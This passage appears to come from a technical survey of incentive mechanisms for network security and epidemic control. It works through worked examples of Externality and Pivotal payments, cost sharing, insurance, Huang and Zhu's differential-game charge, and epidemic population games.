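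In one selfish outcome, only the hub buys protection. It stops at about 2.3 units because further protection would cost the hub more than it saved. Each node then expects to lose 100, and the total cost of protection and expected losses is 730. At the optimum, the hub would buy 3.9 units for 391, each node would expect to lose 20, and the total would be 491.

Under Naghizadeh and Liu's *Externality mechanism*, each node pays the others for the benefit it gets from their protection. At the optimum, one more unit of protection at the hub is worth 20 to each outer node, so each pays 20 for each of the hub's 3.9 units, or 78 in all. The hub receives 313, and every node's cost after these payments is 98. The payments add up to zero, so the designer neither gains nor loses money.

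The designer does not have to know these benefits. Each node proposes how much protection every node should buy and at what prices, and the designer adopts the average of the proposed amounts. The price a node pays depends on the prices two other nodes proposed, so it can't lower its own price. It also pays a penalty if its proposed amounts differ from those of the next node on the list. Naghizadeh and Liu show that every Nash equilibrium of this procedure leads to the optimum, but each node has to make a proposal covering the whole network, which is demanding for the owner of a home computer.

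### Sharing the cost of a neighbour's protection

In the inoculation game, nodes can sometimes reach the optimum by paying towards one another's protection, without a designer to set the amounts. On the earlier ring of 100 nodes, with C = 99 and L = 100, the best plan is to protect every tenth node, but each of those ten would gain by dropping its protection.

Collins suggests that the nodes near each protected node share the price of its protection. In a group of ten, each node pays 9.9. An unprotected node's total cost is 18.9, its share plus an expected loss of 9. If it refused to pay, the protection would lapse and two clusters would merge into one with 19 nodes. The node would save 9.9, but its expected loss would rise by 10, so it keeps paying. The ring's total cost is then 1,800, which is optimal, whereas every equilibrium without cost sharing costs at least 5,000.

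A margin of 0.1 is very small, and Collins points out that protecting slightly fewer nodes makes the arrangement safer. With eight protected nodes spaced as evenly as possible, each share is about 8, and a node that refused to pay would increase its expected loss by at least 12. The total cost rises only to 1,852.

Cost sharing makes the good outcome possible but does not guarantee it. If a single node on the ring is protected and pays for itself, each of the other 99 expects to lose 99. One of them could pay 99 to protect the node on the opposite side, but this would save it only about 50. No node gains by contributing alone, so the total can stay at 9,900. Somebody still has to organise the groups and get everyone to start paying together. Small groups also matter, because each contributor's share is then large enough that the protection would lapse without it.

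### Paying to slow an infection that nobody recovers from

The games so far assume that nodes recover or that protection can block the infection completely. Bouveret and Mandel study a disease with neither a cure nor a vaccine, using the *SI model*, in which infected nodes stay infected. Every node eventually catches the infection, so nodes can only try to delay it until some target date, such as the expected arrival of a treatment. To do this, they invest in making links less contagious, for example through distancing between people or travel restrictions between countries.

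In the *local game*, a node can pay only to weaken its own links. In the *global game*, it can pay to weaken any link in the network, as when one country subsidises disease control in another. In both games, selfish nodes invest too little because the amount spent on a link depends on what weakening it is worth to the node that values it most, when it should depend on what it is worth to all nodes together.

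Bouveret and Mandel prove that, in networks where every pair of nodes is linked, the price of anarchy grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes. They use an example with identical links to argue that no tighter bound holds in general. This result is much worse than the price of anarchy of about 1.5 in the 101-node SIS game, partly because they measure loss differently. A node in the SIS game can lose at most H, but their logarithmic measure, chosen to make the mathematics manageable, has no upper limit. Under this measure, a rise in the probability of infection from 90 to 99 per cent adds as much loss as a rise from zero to 90 per cent.

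Bouveret and Mandel find that a uniform reduction of all contacts, similar to the distancing rules of the COVID-19 pandemic, satisfies some conditions for optimality on a wide range of networks. But an authority has to impose it, and no authority can do so over countries. As a second-best policy, they propose letting nodes subsidise protection elsewhere in the network, which turns the local game into the global one. An earlier version of the study, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic Spreading with Transient Dynamics* (2020), measures the benefit with a *price of autarky*, which compares welfare at equilibrium in the two games.

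Subsidies of this kind help only on some networks. If all nodes and links are identical, the local and global games have the same symmetric equilibrium, because no distant node values a link more than the nodes at its ends do. Subsidies can help more on a network of tightly linked clusters, each connected to the others through a single *bridge node*. In the local game, the bridge nodes weaken their links within their own cluster at least as much as their links to other clusters. With many clusters and a slow infection, the optimum is to weaken the links between clusters more. The other members of a cluster would benefit from this, but they cannot pay for it in the local game.

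### When nodes can refuse to take part

Every scheme discussed so far assumes that nodes have to accept the payments. A designer may want the optimal level of protection, a scheme that pays for itself, and members who join by choice. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that no system of payments can guarantee all three on every network, because a node that leaves still benefits from the protection of those who stay.

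On the five-node star, an outer node inside the scheme expects to lose 20. If it left, the remaining four nodes would choose the level of protection that is best for them as a group, and it would expect to lose 25. Each outer node would therefore pay at most 5 to belong, so the four together would pay at most 20. The hub would bear 330 on its own and bears 411 at the optimum, so it needs at least 81 to take part. The scheme is short by at least 61, although it reduces the network's total cost by 239.

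Under the Externality mechanism, each outer node would bear a cost of 98, slightly less than the 100 it bore in the selfish outcome but much more than the 25 it would bear by leaving while the others stayed. Naghizadeh and Liu also consider the *Pivotal mechanism*, which charges each node for the costs its membership adds to the others, or pays it for the costs its membership saves them. Every node is then willing to join, but the outer nodes pay only about 2 each and the hub receives 320, so the designer must raise the other 311 elsewhere.

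The problem would disappear if the scheme could shut out nodes that don't pay. An outer node that left would then face an expected loss of 100 again, so it would pay up to 80 to belong. Together, the four outer nodes could offer the hub as much as 320, and it needs only 81.

If membership were voluntary on the 101-node network, no node would pay to belong, and the designer would have to cover the whole 26.8. If one node left and went unprotected, the other 100 would still do best to protect 67 of themselves, and the node that left would face no lasting infection and pay nothing.

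Naghizadeh and Liu's proof assumes that nodes choose how much protection to buy, that each extra unit helps less than the one before, and that all nodes know one another's costs. It also assumes that only one node leaves at a time and that the others then choose what is best for themselves. The proof uses counterexamples, so it rules out a scheme that works on every network but not one that works on a particular network. In another of their examples, a node's risk depends mainly on the least protected node in the group, and a parameter ρ sets how strong that dependence is. At ρ = 5, groups of up to nine nodes can have all three properties, but any scheme for ten or more runs a deficit.

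A scheme's survival may depend on what the other members do when one leaves. Suppose three firms each expect to lose 1,000 without protection, protection costs 100 a unit, and a unit reduces the buyer's own risk only half as fast as it reduces the risk of each of the other two. (Formally, a firm's own units count half in the exponent of its expected loss.) At the optimum, each firm bears 169 in protection costs and expected losses. If one firm leaves and the other two keep buying protection, the firm that left bears only 27, so it gains by leaving. But the other two could stop buying instead. The firm that left would then have to protect itself and would bear 522. Its protection would also cover the other two, who would bear only 40 each, so they would lose nothing by stopping.

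Naghizadeh and Liu expect that in a repeated game, members could use such responses to punish those who leave, which could let a scheme meet all three aims. They also find that when nodes depend less on one another, the deficit or the temptation to leave tends to shrink, but so does the saving. The networks that most need a scheme therefore often require the most outside money or compulsion to sustain it.

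### Compulsory membership and insurance

A government can make membership compulsory, and a network operator can have much the same effect by disconnecting nodes that refuse to pay. Nodes then lose more by leaving, because they also lose the benefits of the network. If neither compulsion nor disconnection is possible, the designer may do better by not aiming for the optimum. *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation* finds that letting people contribute what they like can provide more of a shared benefit than any scheme designed to be efficient, because more people choose to take part.

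Insurance is another way to collect the payments. If every node on the 101-node network had to buy insurance, a discount of 0.39 for protected nodes would create the same incentive as the fee. *Cyber Protection Strategies* models such a compulsory market, in which a single insurer sells to all firms and firms improve their security to get a lower price.

Voluntary insurance can easily weaken security, because a firm that has passed part of its losses to an insurer has less reason to prevent them. Khalili, Naghizadeh and Liu show in *Designing Cyber Insurance Policies* that a single firm insured by a profit-seeking insurer never puts in more effort than it would without insurance. They then let the insurer inspect each firm before offering a contract and give a discount to firms that appear more secure. The inspection measures effort with some error, and the insurer covers a chosen share of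 the firm's losses.

With two identical firms whose efforts protect each other, Khalili and colleagues find that insurance with accurate inspections can raise total effort above what the firms would choose uninsured, even though both are free to refuse the contract. An insurer that covers both firms has a reason to reward the protection each gives the other, which neither firm would consider on its own. This works if, at the level of effort a firm would choose alone, a little more effort would reduce the two firms' combined expected losses by more than it costs. For example, if half of each firm's effort carries over to the other, an extra unit has to reduce the firm's own expected loss by more than two-thirds of its cost. If the inspections reveal nothing about effort, insurance reduces security. The insurer therefore has to find out who is protected before it can charge accordingly, as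 does a designer who sets a fee on the unprotected.

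## Setting a penalty for nodes that adjust their contacts over time

A one-time fee suits protection that a node buys once, such as a patch. But a firm facing a computer worm may download less from infected partners for a few days and return to normal when they recover. *A Differential Game Approach to Decentralized Virus-Resistant Weight Adaptation Policy* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) models this kind of protection and derives a charge that rises and falls with the infection. In a *differential game*, each player chooses a plan for a whole period, and the plans together affect something that changes continuously, here the infection.

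### The game

Every link has a direction. If node i draws data from node j, infection can pass from j to i, and node i alone sets the link's strength. Normal strength is 1, the level that works best when there is no infection. A node can weaken a link to any strength down to 0 and restore it later. It has no reason to go above 1 or open new links, since both would lower its payoff and expose it to more infection.

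With wᵢⱼ as the strength of the link, the SIS model becomes

dvᵢ/dt = (1 − vᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼβvⱼ − δvᵢ

Node i has two costs at each moment, Hvᵢ for infection and (k/2)(1 − wᵢⱼ)² for the performance lost on each weakened link. The theory allows other cost functions, but the simulation uses these. Huang and Zhu set H = 1 and k = 0.2, so cutting a link completely adds 0.1 per unit of time, a tenth of the cost of constant infection. Because the link cost is quadratic, a small reduction from full weight adds almost nothing, so a node weakens every link to a possibly infected neighbour at least slightly until the game ends.

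The game ends at a fixed time T. *Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Epidemic Spreading and Human Decision Making* (2021), a review of such models, interprets T as the moment when everyone installs a patch. Each node knows the initial infection levels and, taking the other nodes' plans as given, chooses a plan at the start to minimise its total cost up to T.

### The future cost of infection

A node that weakens a link loses performance now but lowers its infection costs later. Comparing the two requires the node's *costate*, μᵢ, which is how much its future costs rise per unit increase in its current probability of infection. If raising that probability by 0.01 would add 0.05 to its costs between now and T, its costate is 5.

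In the simulation, an infection costs 1 per unit of time and lasts 10 units on average, because the recovery rate is δ = 0.1. The costate of a node from which no other node draws data therefore cannot exceed 10. If such a node also faces no further risk of infection, its costate is about 8.6 with 20 units of time left, 3.9 with five left and zero at T. Further risk lowers the costate, because a node that avoids infection now may well be infected later anyway. For a node with eight full-strength links to neighbours that are infected 40 per cent of the time, the limit falls to about 4.4.

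The rule for setting a link follows from comparing a small gain with a small loss. Suppose node i weakens its link to node j by a further small amount ε for a short time Δt. Its probability of infection falls by ε(1 − vᵢ)βvⱼΔt, which is worth μᵢ times as much in future costs. The lost performance costs it k(1 − wᵢⱼ)εΔt. The node should keep weakening the link until the two are equal, which gives

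wᵢⱼ = 1 − μᵢ(1 − vᵢ)βvⱼ/k

or zero if this is negative.

For example, suppose β = 0.04, the node's probability of infection is 0.2 and its neighbour's is 0.4. Then (1 − vᵢ)βvⱼ = 0.8 × 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.0128. With a costate of 5, the node reduces the link by 5 × 0.0128/0.2 = 0.32, leaving it at 0.68 of normal strength. With a costate of 10, it leaves the link at 0.36. With a costate above about 15.6, it cuts the link.

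The node restores the link as its neighbour recovers, and as T approaches, because its costate then falls to zero. It also protects itself less when it is probably infected already. If its own probability of infection were 0.8 instead of 0.2, a costate of 5 would leave the link at 0.92. *Game-Theoretic Frameworks* calls this a "what-the-heck" mentality. This behaviour does no direct harm to others here, because a node's own links only bring infection in. The review leaves open whether nodes would behave the same way if infection passed in both directions along a link. If they did, they could infect more of their neighbours.

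Nodes adjust their contacts gradually only if each further reduction costs more than the last. If each cost less, nodes would switch links fully on or off.

### What a selfish node leaves out

The costate changes over time according to

−dμᵢ/dt = H − μᵢ(δ + β Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ) + β Σₖ wₖᵢ(1 − vₖ)μᵢₖ

Here μᵢₖ is the future cost *to node i* of a little more infection at node k, and the last sum covers the nodes that draw data from i. The first term is the immediate cost of infection. The second reflects the chance that i recovers, or would have caught the infection anyway. The third counts infection that i passes on, but only the part that eventually comes back to i. If i infects a hundred others and none of them can reinfect it, this term is zero.

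A planner would use the same equation but replace μᵢₖ with the future cost that more infection at k imposes on the whole network. For any course of the infection, the planner's costate for node i is the sum of the costs that slightly more infection at i would impose on each node, including i. None of these costs is negative, so the planner's costate is never lower than the selfish one.

Suppose a little more infection at node i would do 5 units of harm to that node and another 5 to the other nodes combined. In the example above, the selfish node leaves its link at 0.68, while the planner would set it at 0.36.

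Huang and Zhu correct this by charging each node, at every moment, the infection costs of all the other nodes. Each node then bears the whole network's infection costs plus the cost of weakening its own links. The rest of the network's total cost is what the other nodes incur by weakening their links, which the node cannot affect because it takes their plans as given. Any change in a node's plan therefore changes its own cost and the network's total cost by the same amount.

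This makes the game a *potential differential game*, the continuous-time counterpart of the fully linked network's game with a potential function. There the potential function differed from the total cost, but here it is the total cost itself. (Huang and Zhu print it with a minus sign before the link costs, but their argument needs a plus.)

The social optimum is therefore an equilibrium once the charge applies. If one node departs from the optimal plan, the network's total cost cannot fall, so the node's own cost, including the charge, cannot fall either. Huang and Zhu's Theorem 4 also shows that any equilibrium of the game with the charge satisfies the same conditions as the optimum. But other plans may satisfy those conditions too, so the charge is certain to produce the optimum only if the equilibrium and the optimum are both unique.

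### Which infections a node has to pay for

A node needs to pay only for infections at nodes it can infect, directly or through others. Its choices don't affect infections at other nodes, so charging for those would increase its penalty without changing its behaviour.

Huang and Zhu illustrate this with a network of five nodes:

| Node | Nodes its infection can reach | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
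| 1 | none | nothing |
| 2 | 1 | infection at 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 4 | infection at 1, 2 and 4 |
| 4 | 1 | infection at 1 |
| 5 | 1 and 4 | infection at 1 and 4 |

This takes seven charges, whereas charging every node for every other node would take 20. Some of the seven have no effect, because nodes 3 and 5 draw no data from other nodes in this example and so have no links to weaken. The charge changes behaviour only at nodes 2 and 4, which can catch the infection from other nodes and pass it to node 1.

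The direction is easy to get wrong because infection travels in the opposite direction to requests. Node 1 draws data from the others, so they can infect it but it cannot infect them. A designer who followed the links the wrong way would charge node 1 for all four other nodes and charge node 5 nothing. If infection can spread from every node to every other, as on any connected network with two-way links, each node must pay for all the others.

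### Computing the plans

The equations for infection run forwards from known starting levels, while those for the costates run backwards from zero at time T. Huang and Zhu therefore solve them by going back and forth:

1. Each node picks any continuous plan for its links and reports it to the network operator.
2. The nodes use these plans to calculate the course of the infection from the start to T, and report the results.
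3. The operator calculates the costates backwards from T and sends each node its own. It uses the selfish equations to find the selfish outcome and the planner's equations to find the outcome with the charge.
4. Each node updates its links using the rule above, for which it needs only its costate, its own infection level and those of its neighbours.
5. If any plan has changed by more than a small tolerance, the process returns to step 2. Otherwise it stops.

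Huang and Zhu call the algorithm distributed because each node updates its own links. The operator still does the central part of the work in step 3, using information from the whole network. They do not prove that the process always converges, and they describe its results as candidate equilibria.

### The simulation

Huang and Zhu tested the scheme on an artificial network of 150 nodes with an average of about 7.5 links each. The network had a few large hubs, as the internet does, and all its links ran both ways. Every node started with a 16 per cent probability of infection, and the game lasted 20 units of time. As before, β = 0.04, δ = 0.1, H = 1 and k = 0.2. At full link strength, the infection was far above the epidemic threshold.

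Most nodes had their highest costates at the start, so they weakened their links most readily then. They also weakened some links more than others. Node 83 completely cut its link to the largest hub for a time because the hub was heavily infected, but kept another link above half strength.

Hubs weakened their links less than other nodes did. Huang and Zhu attribute this to a hub's need to maintain performance, but in the simulation weakening a link cost a hub no more than it cost any other node. The link rule may also explain the difference, because a hub is so likely to be infected already that weakening any one link does it little good. This is a concern for a designer because an infected hub can reach the most neighbours.

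Total cost was highest when no node weakened its links, lower when nodes weakened them selfishly, and lowest at the social optimum. Huang and Zhu found the same order at every infection cost they tested. The gap between the selfish outcome and the optimum widened as infection became more costly.

### An unexplained result

Huang and Zhu also report that infection was always lower under the selfish plans than at the social optimum. If so, the charge would reduce total cost by letting nodes protect themselves less.

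However, for any given course of the infection, the costate equations give the planner costates at least as high as the selfish ones. This suggests that the planner would weaken links at least as much as selfish nodes would, and weaker links mean less infection. But the comparison is inconclusive because the two sets of plans lead to different courses of infection. For instance, a planner who reduces infection early has less reason to keep links weak later.

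As a further check, the table shows approximate solutions of the same equations for a simpler network, which is large and has few short loops, and in which every node has eight links. All other figures are unchanged.

| | Links at full strength | Selfish plans | Planner's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costate at the start | – | 6 | 20 |
| Link strength at the start | 1 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Infection halfway through | 50% | 38% | 24% |
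| Infection at the end | 66% | 58% | 47% |
| Total cost per node | 9.3 | 8.0 | 7.4 |

The costs rank in the same order as in the simulation, and the price of anarchy is about 1.09. But infection is lower throughout under the planner's plans, contrary to what Huang and Zhu report.

Their network had hubs and this one does not, which might explain the difference. On the five-node star described earlier, the selfish outcome had fewer infections than the optimum because the wrong nodes were protected. Or the curves for the two schemes may be mislabeled, though nothing in the paper confirms this. The paper's costate equation for the game with the charge has a sign error, but this can't explain the reported results. A program that followed the printed equation would leave every link at full strength, so its total cost would match that of doing nothing.

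Later work does not resolve the question. *Game-Theoretic Frameworks* cites this game for the claim that *more* people become infected when individuals pursue their own interests than when they follow a planner's rules, but later repeats the original finding that selfish plans lead to less infection. The review's journal version keeps both statements without explanation. Until someone reruns the simulation, the result on total cost is safer to rely on.

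### Long outbreaks

If an outbreak lasts a long time, the operator may not need to calculate a full plan. Huang and Zhu (2019) show in *Achieving Social Optimum in Dynamic Weight Adaptation for Virus Mitigation* that the game with the penalty can have a *turnpike property*, meaning that links and infection levels adjust quickly at first, stay close to a steady state for most of the period, and move away from it only near the end. The operator can find this steady state by solving a simpler problem in which nothing changes over time.

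The theorem has several conditions, including two technical requirements on the equations near the steady state and a requirement that the game start close enough to that state. Even then, it guarantees only that at least one equilibrium behaves this way.

Huang and Zhu's example has four nodes, with β = 1.6, δ = 0.8, H = 0.5 and k = 1. Each node starts with a 40 per cent probability of infection. Node 1 first weakens its link to node 2 to below half strength, then lets it recover to about 0.63. In the steady state, the nodes are infected between 43 and 65 per cent of the time.

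Huang and Zhu acknowledge that this steady state is only a local optimum. No small change would improve it, but a large one would. By their figures, the steady state costs the network about 1.23 per unit of time. If node 2 instead cut its link to node 4, and nodes 1 and 2 kept their links to each other just below half strength, infection could no longer sustain itself. Once it had faded, the weakened links would cost only about 0.75 per unit of time, so this plan would have a lower total cost over a long enough outbreak. The charge makes the best plan an equilibrium, but in this example nodes could also settle on a considerably worse equilibrium.

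### Collecting and refunding the charge

The charge brings in far more money than the infection costs. On a connected network of N nodes with two-way links, each node pays a charge equal to the infection costs of the other N − 1 nodes, so total payments are N − 1 times the total infection cost. With 150 nodes that are each infected 24 per cent of the time, infection costs the network 36 per unit of time. Each node would owe nearly 36, although its own infection costs it only 0.24, and the operator would collect about 5,400.

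The operator would therefore have to refund the money, but refunding every node equally would destroy the incentive to protect. An equal refund barely weakened that incentive with the one-time fee on the 101-node network. Here, each node would in effect bear the network's average infection cost, which includes only a 150th of the cost of its own infection and a 150th of everyone else's, so it would have less reason to protect itself than with no charge at all.

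A refund fixed in advance avoids this problem. The operator could calculate what each node would owe under the optimal plan and refund that amount whatever happened. A node would then pay nothing on balance if the infection followed the plan, but would still pay in full for any extra infection it caused.

Unlike an ordinary infection charge, this charge does not directly reward nodes for hiding their infections, because a node's own infection counts only toward other nodes' bills. But nodes also gain nothing directly from reporting their infections accurately, and the operator needs those reports to calculate the other nodes' bills.

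### What the scheme takes for granted

Huang and Zhu reject central control partly because the operator would have to be "omniscient", but their penalty requires much of the same knowledge. To charge the nodes, the operator has to know how infected each one is and what infection costs it. It also needs the map of links and every node's plan to calculate the costates. The main difference is that with the penalty, the operator does not have to order anyone to weaken a link.

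The plans also depend only on the infection levels at the start. Huang and Zhu argue that this is acceptable because their equations determine the later levels exactly, and that plans that respond to events would be much harder to calculate. But real infections spread partly by chance, and a node with a fixed plan would not adjust if an outbreak among its neighbours turned out worse than expected. Each node also assumes that the others will keep to their plans even if it changes its own, but real neighbours might weaken their links if they saw its infection rise.

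The mean-field approximation adds to the uncertainty. Huang and Zhu justify it by saying that the network is large and the infection is above the threshold. But weakening links brings the network closer to the threshold, where the approximation is least accurate. *Game-Theoretic Frameworks* describes as an open problem how the plans in this game relate to those that would be best if infection spread at random.

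A designer also has to account for how the game ends. Costs after time T do not count, so nodes restore their links just before T even if infection is high. In the network with eight links per node, the planner lets infection reach 47 per cent by then. This makes sense if the patch also cures infected machines immediately, but not if it only prevents new infections. In Reluga's social distancing game, which *Game-Theoretic Frameworks* also describes, people who are still ill when a vaccine arrives continue to bear the cost of their illness, so they keep their distance until then. To get the same behaviour from nodes in Huang and Zhu's game, the designer would have to add a cost for any infection remaining at T to both the nodes' own costs and the charge.

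## Adjusting incentives when a large population keeps revising its choices

In Huang and Zhu's game, each node commits at the start to a plan for the whole outbreak. Most people instead react as they go, wearing a mask when cases rise and leaving it at home when cases fall. Their behaviour changes the course of the infection, which changes their behaviour again, and a designer has to allow for both effects. The models in this section mostly assume a population so large that no single person affects the totals.

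### Why faster news can mean more infection

Theodorakopoulos, Le Boudec and Baras studied this kind of reaction in *Selfish Response to Epidemic Propagation*. In their model, a worm spreads through random contacts between computers. From time to time, each user learns what share of the network is infected and can switch protection, such as a firewall filter, on or off. Protection costs C and an infection costs L. Users think only about their next contact, so they expect to lose L times the infected share if they go unprotected. They switch protection on when the infected share is above C/L and off when it is below. A user who has just cleaned an infected machine keeps protection on until the next update.

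The more often users receive updates about the infection, the higher the level at which it settles. If users make β contacts per unit of time and clean machines at rate δ, infection holds steady only when the susceptible share equals δ/β, because each infected machine then infects one other on average. This share is the same however often updates arrive. The remaining users are either infected or protected, so a higher infection level means fewer protected users.

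While the infected share I is below C/L, every protected user who receives an update switches protection off. Users become protected at a total rate of δI, by cleaning their machines. If each receives updates at rate u, the protected share P settles where uP = δI. Since the three shares add up to 1,

I = (1 − δ/β)/(1 + δ/u)

or C/L if that is lower. The table shows the result for three contacts a week, infections that last a week on average, and C/L = 0.6.

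| Updates per user | Susceptible | Protected | Infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every four weeks | 33% | 53% | 13% |
| One a week | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Four a week | 33% | 13% | 53% |

When users get more than nine updates a week on the infection level, infection stays at the limit of 60 per cent, because they switch protection on whenever it goes higher. Infrequent updates also have a drawback. With one every four weeks, more than half of users are running protection at any time, and most of them would switch it off if they knew how low the infection was.

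The result depends on recovered users starting out protected. If they became susceptible again at once, as in the SIS model, the speed of updates would make no difference, and infection would settle at the high level that very fast updates produce here. Theodorakopoulos and colleagues prove that the result also holds if users become gradually more likely to protect themselves as infection rises, instead of switching sharply at C/L.

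They then replaced the random contacts with about 72 hours of Bluetooth contacts recorded between 41 devices carried by people at a conference. In the simulations, infections lasted six hours on average and updates came every hour, every six hours or once a day. Infection rose and fell with the daily pattern of contacts, but it reached higher levels when updates were more frequent. This was also true when some users switched protection on at 10 per cent infection and others only at 90 per cent. The users' reactions still followed the model's rule, so the simulations don't show how people respond to news.

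One remedy is to publish infection levels only when they are above C/L. In the model, recovered users would then keep their protection on and the infection would die out, but real users might learn to treat the absence of a report as a sign of safety. A designer can also impose a charge that doubles the cost of infection, which halves C/L from 60 to 30 per cent in the example. But this would reduce infection only from 33 to 30 per cent with weekly updates, and not at all with updates every four weeks, when infection is already at 13 per cent.

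### Networks with unequal numbers of links

With random contacts, everyone faces the same risk and reacts at the same infection level. Satapathi and Hota let people differ in their number of links, d. Protection is only partly effective, leaving a fraction α of the risk. If Θ is the rate at which a randomly chosen neighbour transmits the infection, a susceptible person expects to lose LdΘ without protection and C + αLdΘ with it. Protection is therefore worth buying when

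Θ > C/(L(1 − α)d)

The threshold is lower for people with more links, so they protect themselves first. People who are already infected gain nothing from protection, but they all use it because the penalty for going without it exceeds the inconvenience.

Satapathi and Hota prove that if infection can persist at all, it can persist at only one level. At that level, every susceptible person with more than a certain number of links buys protection, and those with fewer do not. Susceptible people with exactly that number may be split between the two choices.

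In their example, equal numbers of people have one, two, three and four links, L is 20 and protection halves the risk. At a price of 10, the thresholds are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25. Θ settles at 0.42, so only people with three or four links protect themselves. At a price of 8, the threshold for people with two links drops to 0.4. They would all want protection if none of them had it, because Θ would be 0.42, but they would all drop it if they all had it, because Θ would be just under 0.4. Θ therefore settles at exactly 0.4, with about nine in ten of the susceptible people in this group protected. The average infection level falls from about 68 to 64 per cent.

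Solving their equations for other prices shows that a subsidy can be wasted. At any price between about 8.5 and 12.7, the same two groups buy protection and the infection level is the same, so a subsidy that cut the price from 12 to 9 would have no effect on either. If costs varied within each group, as they do in reality, the response would be smoother, but a small subsidy could still achieve little if few people were close to their threshold for buying protection.

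The proof shows that there is only one lasting infection level, but only simulations show that the population reaches it. Satapathi and Hota also assume that people change their behaviour faster than the infection spreads. That assumption is plausible for masks during a widely reported epidemic, but less so for protection that takes weeks to arrange.

### Two strains at once

A virus may mutate while people are adjusting to it. *Bi-Virus SIS Epidemic Propagation under Mutation and Game-theoretic Protection Adoption* (Maitra, Hota and Srivastava, 2025) models two strains, one more contagious than the other. Nobody can have both at once, and protection reduces the risk from each by the same factor. A susceptible person buys protection if it would reduce their total expected loss from the two strains by more than its price.

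Maitra and colleagues prove that more protection lowers infection with both strains, provided that people catch each strain faster than they recover from it or it mutates. Protection choices are therefore strategic substitutes, and there is only one equilibrium. In it, everybody buys protection if the price is below a lower threshold, nobody does if it is above an upper threshold, and some people do if it is in between.

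Suppose the strong strain spreads at a rate of 0.6 per day and the weak one at 0.4. Infections with either last five days on average and cost 100, and protection halves the risk. The strong strain also mutates into the weak one at a rate of 0.05 per day. Under the model's equations, everyone buys protection if its price is below 4, and nobody buys it above 14. If nobody is protected, 23 per cent of people have the strong strain and 35 per cent have the weak one. If everyone is protected, those figures fall to 7 and 10 per cent.

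The weak strain is 1.5 times as common as the strong one in both cases. A designer therefore can't use this kind of protection to eliminate only the more contagious strain. As long as the infection persists, the mutation rate determines which strains survive. The strong strain would disappear whatever people did if it mutated into the weak one at a rate above 0.1 per day. If mutation ran only from weak to strong, the weak strain would disappear instead.

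### Paying people to reach the lowest affordable infection level

A designer who can pay people to take precautions has to decide which precautions to pay for, how much to pay, and how to adjust the payments as infection levels change. Martins, Certório and La (2023), in *Epidemic population games and evolutionary dynamics*, solve this problem for a disease that gives temporary immunity. They call the combined model of infection, choices and payments an *epidemic population game*.

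If S, I and R are the susceptible, infected and immune shares of the population, and births are few enough to ignore, their equations are

dI/dt = BSI − δI

dR/dt = δI − ωR

Here δ is the recovery rate and ω is the rate at which immunity wears off. Each option i has a transmission rate βᵢ and a cost cᵢ. B is the average transmission rate, with each βᵢ weighted by the share of people who choose option i. People keep reconsidering their choices and tend to move to options with a higher payoff, which is the payment minus the cost.

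If B stays constant and is above δ, the infected share settles at

I = (ω/(ω + δ))(1 − δ/B)

Reducing B is therefore the way to reduce lasting infection. Martins and colleagues assume that even the safest option leaves B above δ, so the infection cannot be eliminated. The aim is the lowest B that the budget allows.

Suppose infection lasts 10 days and immunity 200 days, both within or close to the ranges they quote for COVID-19. People can do nothing (a transmission rate of 0.3 at no cost), wear a mask (0.2 at a cost of 1 per day) or keep their distance (0.15 at a cost of 3 per day).

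| Budget per person per day | Best affordable behaviour | B | Lasting infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nobody takes precautions | 0.30 | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | half wear masks | 0.25 | 2.9% |
| 1 | everyone wears a mask | 0.20 | 2.4% |
| 2 | half wear masks, half keep their distance | 0.175 | 2.0% |

The second unit of money prevents about half as much infection as the first, because distancing costs more per unit of reduced transmission. If that cost keeps rising, as Martins and colleagues assume, the best plan mixes at most two neighbouring options.

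With a budget of 2, the basic payments are 1 for masks and 3 for distancing, which exactly cover their costs, and doing nothing carries a small charge. People are then indifferent between masks and distancing, so these payments alone would not keep them evenly split. Even if the population had this even split, which is the right one, from the first day of an outbreak, infection would still peak at about 11 per cent, over five times its long-run level, because almost nobody would be immune yet.

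The mechanism therefore adds an adjustable amount, qβᵢ, to each basic payment. When q is negative, everyone receives less, but the riskiest options lose most. At q = −10, for instance, distancing loses 1.5, masks lose 2 and doing nothing loses 3, so people move towards distancing. The planner changes q according to

dq/dt = υ²(B\* − B) + D

where B\* is the target transmission rate and υ is a weight that the planner chooses. The first term lowers q when people are taking more risks than the target allows. D is a longer expression that compares the present infected and immune shares with the levels at which they would settle if behaviour stayed as it is. At the start of an outbreak both shares are far below those levels, so D is negative. The payments thus favour safer choices before case numbers are high.

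### What the proof guarantees

Martins and colleagues prove that infection, immunity and the transmission rate all converge to their targets, whatever their starting values, as long as somebody is infected. Average spending per person may temporarily exceed the budget but stays within it in the long run.

The planner doesn't need to know exactly how people revise their choices, because the guarantee covers a broad class of rules. Under one such rule, people switch to a better option at a rate proportional to the gain, up to a maximum. But people must stop switching when, and only when, no other option would give them a higher payoff. Pure imitation fails this condition because people who copy one another may never try an option that nobody around them uses.

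The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, a single number calculated from the current infection level, choices and payments. This number never rises and is lowest at the target. Its starting value therefore limits how high infection can peak. For example, if it starts at 5 and would have to be at least 6 for 8 per cent of people to be infected, infection can never reach 8 per cent. The planner can calculate this limit in advance.

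A simpler scheme would ignore the epidemic and pay people according to how many others had chosen each option. For many revision rules it would lead to the same transmission rate in the end, but it would give no useful limit on infection along the way.

The original mechanism assumes that the disease kills few people compared with other causes of death. *Epidemic Population Games With Nonnegligible Disease Death Rate* (Certório, Martins and La, 2022) extends it to deadlier diseases.

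### When people misjudge the payments

People may know only roughly what each option is worth to them. Park, Certorio and colleagues (2024), in *Epidemic Population Games And Perturbed Best Response Dynamics*, represent this with random errors. In their main example, the share of people who choose an option is proportional to e^(payoff/μ), where μ measures the size of the errors.

The basic payments of the first mechanism then produce the wrong mix. With a budget of 1.5 in the example above, a quarter of the population should keep their distance and three-quarters should wear masks. Payments that make the two equally attractive would lead equal numbers to choose each, and some people would mistakenly do nothing. To get the intended three-to-one ratio, the planner has to make masks more attractive than distancing by about 1.1μ. Park and colleagues recalculate the target and the payments to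 allow for errors, and propose a way to estimate μ from data.

A higher weight υ moves behaviour to its target faster but may slow the approach of infection to its own lasting level. The published version of *Epidemic Population Games And Perturbed Best Response Dynamics* adds an upper limit on what the planner may have to spend at any moment. A planner can then weigh a lower infection peak against the extra money needed to achieve it.

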